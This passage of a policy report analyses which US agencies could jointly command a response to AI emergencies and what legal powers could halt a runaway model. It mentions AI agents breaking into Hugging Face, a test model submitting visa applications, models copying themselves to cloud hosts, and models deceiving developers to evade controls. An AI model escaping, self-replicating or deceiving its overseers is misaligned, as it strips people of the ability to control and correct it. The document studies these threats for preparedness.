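| Laye's Warp Speed for AI | Automate AI research | No estimate | 1 year | Speed of AI research |

Software repair is the only one of these tasks that a command could plausibly start and finish during an emergency. If an AI system were attacking hospitals through a few known flaws, the command could aim to have every hospital install the patches within a week. It could check each day which hospitals had installed them and send engineers to those that had fallen behind. For flaws without a patch, it could pay several teams to write one and use the first that passed testing.

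Protecting weights and finding hidden faults would take years of preparation. In a crisis, the secure prototypes in Nevo's plan could still house a model whose importance became clear only after training. A command could set a deadline for moving the model to one of these sites and removing the copies held elsewhere, but only if the government had already built the site.

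## Which agencies could be paired?

HHS and the Defense Department were a good match in 2020 because each had what the other lacked. HHS had the subject knowledge, and federal law puts its secretary in charge of the government's medical response to a public health emergency. The Defense Department had the planners and contracting officers, and it had no vaccine regulator to compete with the FDA.

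For AI, no department has a duty to respond to emergencies comparable to that of HHS, and the government's knowledge of advanced models is scattered. Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, lists more than a dozen offices with a role in AI security in its mid-2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The offices involved also change quickly. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, and within a few months his department was leading the federal effort on software flaws. If the next alarm concerns biology, Horizon expects a different set of offices to come forward.

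### What each agency would bring

The table covers the agencies most likely to supply half of a joint command.

| Agency | What it would bring | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Experience testing models, and voluntary agreements with frontier developers | Can't order a developer to do anything |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Export controls on chips and, since June 2026, on access to a model | Powers aimed at foreign users |
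| Energy Department and its laboratories | Supercomputers, classified sites, and nuclear, chemical and biological expertise | Few people trained to chase intruders through networks |
| National Security Agency (Defense) | Some of the government's best technical cyber staff, and foreign intelligence | Works largely in secret, which makes its findings hard for outsiders to check |
| Cyber Command (Defense) | Military teams for operations in cyberspace | Has little role inside private American networks |
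| Research and engineering office (Defense) | Research money and technical staff | Set up for research, not for emergencies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (Homeland Security) | Contacts in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors | Has lost about a third of its staff |
| FBI (Justice) | Investigators with search and arrest powers | Little experience testing frontier models |

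CAISI comes closest to having the subject knowledge that HHS had. It tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and it has examined Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. But the two directives President Trump signed in June 2026 gave it very little to do. Executive Order 14409 only requires other agencies to consult its parent agency about testing, and a companion national security memorandum, NSPM-11, doesn't mention the Commerce Department. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". OpenAI and others in the industry objected, arguing that a civilian agency should do the evaluating.

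Funding is another weakness. In fiscal 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, and gave CISA about $2.9 billion. Even a large increase since then would leave CAISI tiny compared with HHS, which during Warp Speed had its own contracting staff and a research agency with a budget of tens of billions of dollars a year.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its new name. In an emergency, that arrangement might get test results to the president sooner. But Operation Warp Speed let the FDA deal with manufacturers directly, which helped keep the regulator separate from the people trying to meet the deadline. A command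 that included CAISI would rely on one of its own members to confirm that the danger had passed.

The Commerce Department has more power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The bureau has traditionally controlled chips and the machines that make them, but the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models extended the same powers to AI models. If the department regularly uses them this way, the bureau could become an important part of any emergency response, though its powers are poorly suited to an American model running on American computers.

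The Energy Department's main asset is its 17 national laboratories. They operate some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they already have guarded sites and staff with security clearances. Under NSPM-11, the department must commission new high-security computing facilities and a "test range" where agencies can try out AI for national security work. In 2025, when CAISI's future was also uncertain, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named the department as one agency that could be responsible for testing whether AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

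The laboratories have independent operators and also work for other agencies and outside clients. A command would therefore need an agreement with each laboratory about which staff and machines the command could claim in a crisis, and what would happen to the interrupted work.

The NSA and Cyber Command, both part of the Defense Department, already share a leader, General Joshua Rudd. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, while Cyber Command carries out military operations. Cyber Command's main force was planned as 133 teams with about 6,200 people, far more than any civilian agency could assign to an AI emergency at short notice. But most of these people have other duties, and a foreign government might choose to attack during the emergency.

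The NSA also has an AI Security Center, which works with CAISI on testing. Under NSPM-11, it is to partner with willing companies to test their defenses in joint exercises, help vet their staff and make their data centers harder to break into. These relationships would be useful in a crisis because the engineers on both sides would already know each other.

Developers have mixed relations with the Defense Department as a whole. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A month later, NSPM-11 ordered national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the order as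 a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon. Vaccine makers had no such dispute with the Defense Department when it placed their orders in 2020.

The Defense Department might also take on more of the planning. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require war games about AI crises and plans for the government's response. It appears to assign this work to a body within the department. The topics include models that act on their own, deceive people strategically or help build more powerful AI, which covers much of what officials would need to prepare for in a loss-of-control case.

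CISA, the cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security, knows the people a command would have to protect. It can issue binding orders about the computer systems of most civilian federal agencies, but not those of private companies. It also runs a cyber defense program with leading AI companies. But by mid-2026 it was on its third acting director. Without stable leadership, CISA could advise a joint command but would struggle to provide half of the command's staff.

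The FBI is the lead federal agency for investigating computer intrusions. Its agents can get warrants, seize servers and interview employees, which would help if a developer or cloud host were hiding something. Those powers could also make a company's engineers more cautious about what they tell the government in the first hours.

### Two arrangements that already exist

The government has had a plan for dividing up major cyber incidents since July 2016, when President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41. It applies to incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, among other things. The directive gives three agencies a lead role:

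- The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads the "threat response", which means investigating the attack, finding out who is behind it and looking for ways to disrupt them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

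The agencies then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to work on the incident. They did this, with support from the NSA, in December 2020, three days after the public learned that Russian hackers had put malicious code into SolarWinds software updates. When hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software a few months later, the government invited private companies into the group for the first time. In an AI emergency, the group would need to include companies from the start, since the developer and the cloud hosts would do most of the technical work.

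The group is quick to form partly because it changes so little. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and legal powers, and no one leading the group can order the FBI to lend agents to CISA, so it is not a joint command. Whether it would be enough depends on how often the agencies disagreed and how much time they had to settle disputes.

The directive also assumes that one party attacked another, which doesn't easily fit an escaped AI system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was clearly the victim, so CISA would have had someone to help. But an FBI investigation of the intruder would have led to OpenAI, whose engineers were best able to explain what the agents were doing. Officials would want those engineers to talk freely, but their lawyers would probably tell them not to. A command could reduce the problem by separating the technical team from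 the investigators and agreeing beforehand on what information would pass between them.

The other precedent is the Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team. The government created its forerunner in the 1970s after an extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The team draws on scientists and engineers who have ordinary jobs, many at the weapons laboratories, and travel to an emergency when the department calls. In 1978 they helped Canada search its far north for radioactive debris from a crashed Soviet satellite.

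The nuclear team shows how specialists can assist a response without running it. In a nuclear terrorism case, the FBI would lead the investigation, military specialists would help disable the device, and the laboratory scientists would advise them on how it works. The government keeps the scientists on call and trains them with the other agencies, which costs far less than employing a full-time force for an event that may never happen.

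An AI version would face two difficulties. First, the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that built them, and rival companies may not want each other's engineers looking inside their systems. The Energy Department can call directly on the people who design American nuclear weapons because they work for government laboratories. Second, no detector can find a hidden copy of a model from outside the building, whereas a nuclear search team can carry instruments that detect radiation.

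### Comparing three pairs

Commerce, Energy and Defense are the most plausible partners for a joint command because, between them, they have the main things HHS and the Defense Department had in 2020. The table rates the possible pairs. The ratings are judgments based on what the departments do now, and a new law or new leadership could change them.

| Test | Commerce with Defense | Commerce with Energy | Energy with Defense |
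|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of frontier models | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| People ready to respond | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Secure computers | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Powers over private companies | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Ties to developers | Strong, but strained | Strong | Partial |
| Best use in a loss-of-control case | An escaped model | A suspect model still at its developer | A model on military or other classified networks |
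| Best use in a cyberattack | Supporting CISA and the FBI | Studying the attacker's model | Defending power and military systems |

No pair has strong powers over private companies. Commerce has export controls, Energy can issue emergency orders about the electricity supply, and Defense can place or withhold contracts. These powers weren't designed to make a cloud host search its machines overnight, so the choice of departments can't settle the legal question.

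In the earlier loss-of-control example, a model has copied itself from its developer's site to computers at three cloud hosts. Commerce and Defense would divide the work much as HHS and Defense did in 2020. CAISI's staff would know whom to call at the developer and might have already tested the model. Defense officers would run the operations center, track each host's search and follow up on late replies. The NSA could look for signs of copies abroad, which neither CAISI nor the companies could do well.

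Commerce and Energy would be a better choice before the model escaped. In the first scenario by Wasil and colleagues, safety staff fear that a model is about to escape. CAISI and laboratory scientists could examine it together at a secure site without involving the military, which might make the developer more willing to hand it over. If they decided to halt it, the Energy Department could help grid operators manage the sudden fall in demand. But once copies started spreading, this pair would have to borrow most of its operations staff.

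Energy and Defense have the most practice at working together. For decades, Energy has designed and maintained the country's nuclear warheads and Defense has deployed them, and a joint council settles questions that affect both departments. They also have many people with security clearances, which would be valuable if the runaway system were already on a military network. If it were a commercial model, though, they would lack CAISI's agreements and might not know enough about the model to choose the right machines to shut down.

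Commerce and Defense are therefore the best general pair for loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found that some of these scenarios require nearly every capability they rated, so a pair with no serious gap in staff or knowledge is safer than one that excels in a single area. But the case for this pair depends heavily on CAISI. If the administration moved CAISI's testing to the laboratories, Energy would become the natural partner for Defense.

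Energy could still have an important job outside the leadership, with its laboratories checking CAISI's conclusion that a model had stopped or was safe to restart. The laboratories have the computers and scientists to do this, and they would be under less pressure to end the emergency quickly. This would be closer to the FDA's role than letting the command judge its own results.

An AI-enabled cyberattack calls for a different arrangement. If criminals used a stolen model to break into hundreds of hospitals, the agencies with the clearest duties would be CISA, which would warn other hospitals and help them fix the vulnerabilities, and the FBI, which would trace the attackers. Neither is in any of the three pairs. Putting Commerce and Defense in charge would mean either giving those duties to new people during the attack or having two sets of officials call the same hospitals.

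Using the existing coordination group and adding what it lacks would be simpler. CAISI could explain what the model can do and what its next attacks might look like. Cyber Command could act against the attackers' servers overseas. The developer could close any accounts the attackers were using, though this would not help if they were running their own copy of the model. The remaining argument for a stronger command would be that CISA has lost staff. The Defense Department could lend people to CISA, as it lent logisticians to the vaccine program, without taking over CISA's relationships with hospitals and utilities.

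Officials may not know at first whether an attack on hospitals, for example, came from criminals using an AI system or from a system acting alone, since both would look the same to the hospitals. If each kind of case had its own command, the government could lose hours deciding which one to activate, then have to transfer the work if it chose wrong. Starting every response with the cyber coordination group would avoid that delay, provided someone from CAISI joined the first call. The president could then put Commerce and Defense in charge if the evidence pointed to loss of control.

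### How the Super Intelligence Force is organized

President Trump chose none of these pairs when he created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders, who serve as vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, who runs its research and engineering office
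- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, so CAISI, the laboratories and CISA would depend on others to represent them in the group's leadership.

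The choice of chair makes more sense for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Clayton's office already leads intelligence support under the 2016 directive, and it would probably hear first about a foreign government using AI for an attack. It has much less to do with a model that escapes from an American company. The job also gives its holder limited experience of command. Congress created it after the September 11 attacks to coordinate the intelligence agencies, but most of them belong to other departments, such as the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

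Clayton said the Force's purpose is to assess AI's risks and opportunities while preventing regulation that would stifle innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. These aims are compatible with running an emergency response, but they suggest the administration had ordinary AI policy in mind.

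The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to an announcement by the group (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The period ends on February 12, 2027. Clayton said in an interview that the first meeting also set up protocols and several committees (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

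Its first large task is a report on AI risks, which it commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to loss of control. The council may have trouble looking neutral. When Horizon wrote its guide, the members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who both have a lot of money at stake in AI.

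The charter gave the Force a schedule, but executive officials can't use a charter to give themselves new legal powers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Any emergency plan the Force writes would therefore have to rely on the existing powers of its members' agencies. The FBI would still need warrants, and the Commerce Department would still have to act through export controls.

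An emergency command would need the incident reporting system more than any other part of the Force's work. Michael is in charge of building the system, which AI companies would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards. The Force's leaders had already warned companies, after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

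A good system could remove several hours from the start of a response. It could also add confusion, because it will be one of several. Companies report software flaws to the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse and cyberattacks to CISA or the FBI, and the bill described by Representative Lieu's office would send reports of AI incidents to the Commerce Department. A developer that found its model attacking a hospital through an unknown software flaw might have reason to contact all of them. The simplest remedy would be one emergency number, answered by a duty officer who must inform every agency.

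The Justice Department created its own AI task force in November. According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. This gives the Force a route to prosecutors and the FBI. It also brings back the conflict between investigating a developer and needing its help, since a company may be reporting an incident to Michael while Justice Department lawyers consider whether to sue it.

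Most recently, in early December, the Force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Even so, the safety teams could at least give a command a contact at each company.

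### Does the Force command or only coordinate?

Operation Warp Speed and the Force both bring several agencies together at the president's request, but they have little else in common.

| Feature | Operation Warp Speed | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Two department secretaries, with a chief adviser and a chief operating officer running the work | A chair and three vice chairs, who all run agencies of their own |
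| Money | At least $10 billion committed within five months | No announced budget |
| Staff | Hundreds of health officials, plus military officers assigned to the program | Drawn from its members' agencies |
| Powers | Large contracts, and priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act | Its members' existing powers, and voluntary promises from companies |
| Product | Vaccine doses | A risk report, a reporting system and safety deadlines for companies |

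The Force only coordinates, as Trump said it would. Its leaders can call a meeting, ask for a study and press companies to set dates. Nothing the administration has announced lets them take staff from CISA, spend the Energy Department's money or order the NSA to drop other work. Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, answered to the two secretaries who controlled most of the staff and money it needed.

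Within three months of its launch, Operation Warp Speed had placed its first production orders with all six vaccine companies. After two months, the Force had commissioned a report, begun work on a reporting system and obtained a set of deadlines. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Force, because the vaccine program started during a pandemic and had a product to buy. The Force was created to decide on policy before a disaster, and it could do that well without a contracting office.

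Coordination can also be stronger than it looks when the president supports it. The Force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, so its leaders could take a dispute between two departments to someone who can settle it the same day. The cyber coordination group usually has to go through National Security Council staff first. The members also have some powers of their own. Michael's office funds research that developers want to join, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that misleads the public about the safety of its products.

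Trump could start turning the Force into a command without a new law. He could name one full-time operations chief, as Perna was for vaccines, and tell the departments to assign people to that officer for the length of an emergency. Commerce and Defense could sign a memorandum now on who would lead each task and how the command would close. Clayton and the vice chairs could then concentrate on decisions that only senior officials can make, such as whether to approve a shutdown at many sites. As the Force stands, those officials would have to organize the response themselves while running their agencies.

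## What legal power would the command have over developers and data centers?

A joint command would have only the legal powers of the agencies in it and any that the president could lawfully delegate to its leaders. In the earlier example, where a model is running without permission at three cloud hosts, the command would need to demand the hosts' records, make the hosts search their machines, and stop the machines. A law that gives it one of these powers may not give it the others. Federal law gives the government fairly strong powers to demand information, but patchier powers to make a company work for it. Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI system.

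The command's legal power would matter mainly if a company refused to help, because the law determines what happens then. The law also determines whether customers can sue a company that agrees.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Operation Warp Speed used to get supplies, was still in force on December 5, 2026, but most of its powers were due to expire on December 11. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), had extended them from September 30. Congress has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A command that depended on the act could lose its main legal power during an emergency.

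The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that don't expire. One protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud host might therefore prefer an order to a request, because customers could sue it for switching off their machines voluntarily.

The Defense Production Act is easy to invoke because the president only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for the national defense, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The act also lets the government demand records and reports. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report the training of their largest models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court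 had ruled on whether the act authorized that requirement.

Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The command could probably use this to make a cloud host search its machines, or to get engineers from a security firm.

The act is much harder to use for making a developer stop running a model. A priority order determines which customer a company serves first, so the government has to be buying something, and a halt involves no purchase.

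The better argument relies on a neighboring clause, which lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or stop using a facility. In 1942, the government closed gold mines under wartime laws that became a model for the act. In April 2020, it used the act itself to restrict exports of masks and gloves. But officials closed the mines to free workers and equipment for more useful metals, and restricted exports to keep masks for American hospitals, whereas with a runaway model the government would want nobody to use the machines at all.

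The president must also make findings about scarcity before using Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The act's text ties those findings to controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, so lawyers could dispute whether they apply to a few data centers. A command might try to reserve the machines for the government and leave them idle. A judge would find the reservation more convincing if the government needed some of the machines, for instance to run hospital software moved from another site.

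The bill described in that report would extend the act to September 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would barely restrict an AI command, since the president can declare a national emergency with a signature. The bill's changes to Title I would not add a power to halt anything.

### Emergency economic powers and export controls

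The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president investigate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States.

That suits the theft scenario. If a foreign intelligence service were running stolen weights on rented American computers, the government could order the cloud host to freeze the account and hand over its records. The act would fit poorly if an American model escaped from an American company, because the threat and most of the property would be domestic. Government lawyers could point to the developer's foreign customers or shareholders, but a court might doubt that these ties made the threat foreign. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning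 Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. This suggests judges would also look closely at a novel use of the act against AI.

The Commerce Department can use export controls without a declared emergency. It can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review. A developer that can't quickly separate foreign users and employees from American ones may have to take a model offline for everyone. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shows how much pressure the department can apply this way. But export controls give it no clear authority over a model that is neither sent abroad nor shared with foreign nationals.

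### Cutting communications and power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in federal law to an explicit shutdown power. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war involving the United States, the government can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or take it over. Congress defined wire communication to include the equipment and services that support it, so the power could plausibly cover a data center's network connections. It is much less clear whether it covers computers that are only running a model.

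The larger obstacle is that the section's powers over wires require at least a threat of war, while its powers over radio apply in any proclaimed national emergency. A Chinese attack using AI might trigger the powers over wires, but an accident at an American developer would not. The section also has little on making companies search their machines, and it requires the government to pay for what it closes or uses.

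The Federal Power Act grants two emergency powers over electricity. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a shortage or another emergency. The usual purpose of these orders is to prevent outages. The department could argue that directing "delivery" includes ordering a company to deliver less to one customer, but that would run contrary to the section's normal use.

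Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, lets the energy secretary issue orders to protect or restore the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. The orders last up to 15 days and can be renewed. A malicious electronic attack on the grid is one ground for a declaration, so an AI system attacking power stations might well qualify. The orders can cover both owners and users of critical electric infrastructure, and those users could include some data centers. But an AI system that was copying itself or robbing banks without attacking the grid would not trigger the section. Even a valid order might not stop a site with its own generators.

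### Contracts and court orders

A contract can give the government almost any power the company agrees to. Federal contracts commonly let an official stop the work for 90 days. Such a clause would let the Defense Department halt an AI service it was paying for, but it would not let the department stop banks or the developer's own researchers from using the same model.

A command could go further by paying cloud hosts in advance to keep searchable records, answer calls at night and halt named machines on request. This is harder to arrange now because the stopgap law bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). A contract would also bind only the companies that signed it. If one broke its promise, the government would usually have to sue for money, long after the emergency was over.

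Courts can authorize action against specific machines. In April 2021, after the Microsoft Exchange hacks, the FBI got a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. Agents might use the same method to remove a rogue model from rented computers. This supports Colgan and colleagues' conclusion that the courts are the realistic route to a forced shutdown. But a search warrant requires evidence of a crime, and there may not have been one if an AI system escaped by accident. Agents also have to identify the computers to the judge, so they would need the hosts' records before applying for a warrant.

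### Why a report gives officials no power to act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, describe the risks of new models before releasing them, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

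Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that quietly copied itself to another company's computers might not be reportable until it had hurt someone. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

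Both deadlines are long compared with the 25 hours it took to stop the machines in the earlier example. Even with an immediate report, officials would only learn that something had gone wrong. SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to file a report. It doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to do anything. A company that reported on time could keep the model running without breaking the reporting rule.

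Wasil and colleagues propose placing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, to give the government better information. These auditors could raise the alarm in minutes, but unless Congress gave them more authority, they would have to call someone else to stop a model.

### The steel seizure case and the question of compensation

The president can't fill these gaps just by declaring an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

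The Defense Production Act was part of that case. In 1952 it still let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had avoided using that power because they found the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Congress let the power expire the next year, so a president who seized a data center today would be claiming a power that Congress once granted with conditions and no longer grants.

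Under Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, now the usual guide to such cases, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A halt order issued under the wire communications power during a threat of war would have strong legal support. An order based only on the president's general duty to protect the country would at best fall in the uncertain middle category.

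Courts may have little chance to intervene in a short emergency. A federal judge took three weeks to block the steel seizure, while the whole response in the earlier example takes four days. The legal weakness would matter before a court ruled, because a developer's lawyers would have to decide within an hour or two whether to obey.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Whether a temporary halt counts as a taking depends partly on whether officials take possession of the property. In 1951, the Supreme Court held that the government owed a coal mine's owner for losses after seizing the mine during a wartime strike. In 1958, however, the Court denied compensation to owners of the gold mines closed in 1942, because the government had ordered the mines to stop operating but had not taken possession of them.

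A command that told a cloud host to switch off its own machines would therefore be less likely to face a large bill than one that sent soldiers to run the building. Neither outcome is certain, and a broad order would cause losses of about $1.47 billion at the costs assumed in the example. Under section 706, an owner who rejects the government's offer can take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest. A new AI law could include the same rule to give companies less reason to resist.

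### How oil spill law puts officials in charge

Oil spill law shows how Congress could give officials control without making them do the technical work. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress strengthened the Clean Water Act so that federal officials can direct all cleanup work by companies and state agencies. In a serious spill, they must direct it. These officials usually come from the Coast Guard for spills at sea and the Environmental Protection Agency for spills inland.

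The company responsible for a spill normally supplies the workers and pays. Ship owners and many oil facilities must have a plan for the worst likely spill, name someone with authority to carry it out, and sign contracts for equipment beforehand. The law caps some of a company's liability but lifts the cap if the company unreasonably refuses to help or disobeys an order. A trust fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, lets officials begin work before anyone has settled who owes what.

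This arrangement would suit a loss-of-control case, since the developer's engineers know the model best. During the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the government relied on BP's equipment and knowledge of the well. The arrangement can be uncomfortable, because officials have to judge advice from the company that caused the disaster. It also requires identifying a responsible party, which may be hard when several companies share control of an AI system.

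The same disaster also shows the limits of this authority. Officials had clear power to direct BP at the leaking well. But when the Interior Department suspended drilling at 33 other deepwater sites, a judge blocked the order within a month, and the department had to issue a new one. Officials could face the same problem under an AI law that let them halt one dangerous system but was vague about similar systems at other companies.

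### Proposals for new powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, is the bill closest to an emergency halt power. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

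This would close the largest gap in existing law by settling whether the government can give the order. But if Commerce and Defense led the command, they would have to ask Homeland Security to sign the order, unless Congress let the president assign the power elsewhere.

In September, the Senate blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's attempt to speed up a bill requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism, but did not vote on the bill itself, according to Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. Other senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Unless the draft included its own reporting rules, it could strengthen the federal government's power to act while removing the state rules that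 help officials know when to use it.

AI companies disagree about how much power to give the government. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The plan resembles how aviation regulators test aircraft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it would also let officials reverse a release, while the evaluator OpenAI proposed eight days earlier could not block one.

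A power over releases would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as in the loss-of-control scenario. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this proposal the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

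These rules would be most useful before an emergency. Evaluators could warn that a model was becoming dangerous, and officials could stop its training while the model was still in one place. Once a model had escaped, blocking the next training run would not stop the copies already running.

Critics worry about who would benefit from such powers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company was shaping rules to suit itself. The concern is reasonable because a large developer can pay for auditors and withstand waiting periods more easily than a small rival. It applies less to a narrow power to halt a system that is already out of control, which would cover large developers too.

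Emergency powers also tend to grow. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that a law meant to mobilize industry for war has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy, as both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense. Recent presidents have used the act for clean energy and natural gas. A president with broad power to halt AI could use it to punish a company over a political dispute, or threaten to use it without ever having to defend the threat in court.

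Supporters offer some safeguards. Anthropic warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and Wasil and colleagues want written triggers for emergency plans. The Defense Production Act bill requires a declared emergency, but this is a weaker protection because the president makes the declaration. A short time limit would be stronger, and the 15 days in section 215A would have been more than enough for the four-day response in the earlier example. Congress could also require each order to name the system and the sites, and let a judge review the order within days while the machines stay off.

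None of these bills is likely to help soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to push AI legislation when they take control of Congress in January, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Until one becomes law, a command would have to work with the powers in the table. The last row, oil spill law, is only for comparison.

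| Law | Demand information | Make a company act | Make it stop | Does it reach a US developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Yes, to fill government orders | Doubtful | Yes, unless the act has lapsed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes, about foreign-linked property | Yes, for the same property | Yes, for the same property | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest |
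| Export controls | Yes | Little | Indirectly, by blocking foreign access | Yes, if foreigners have access |
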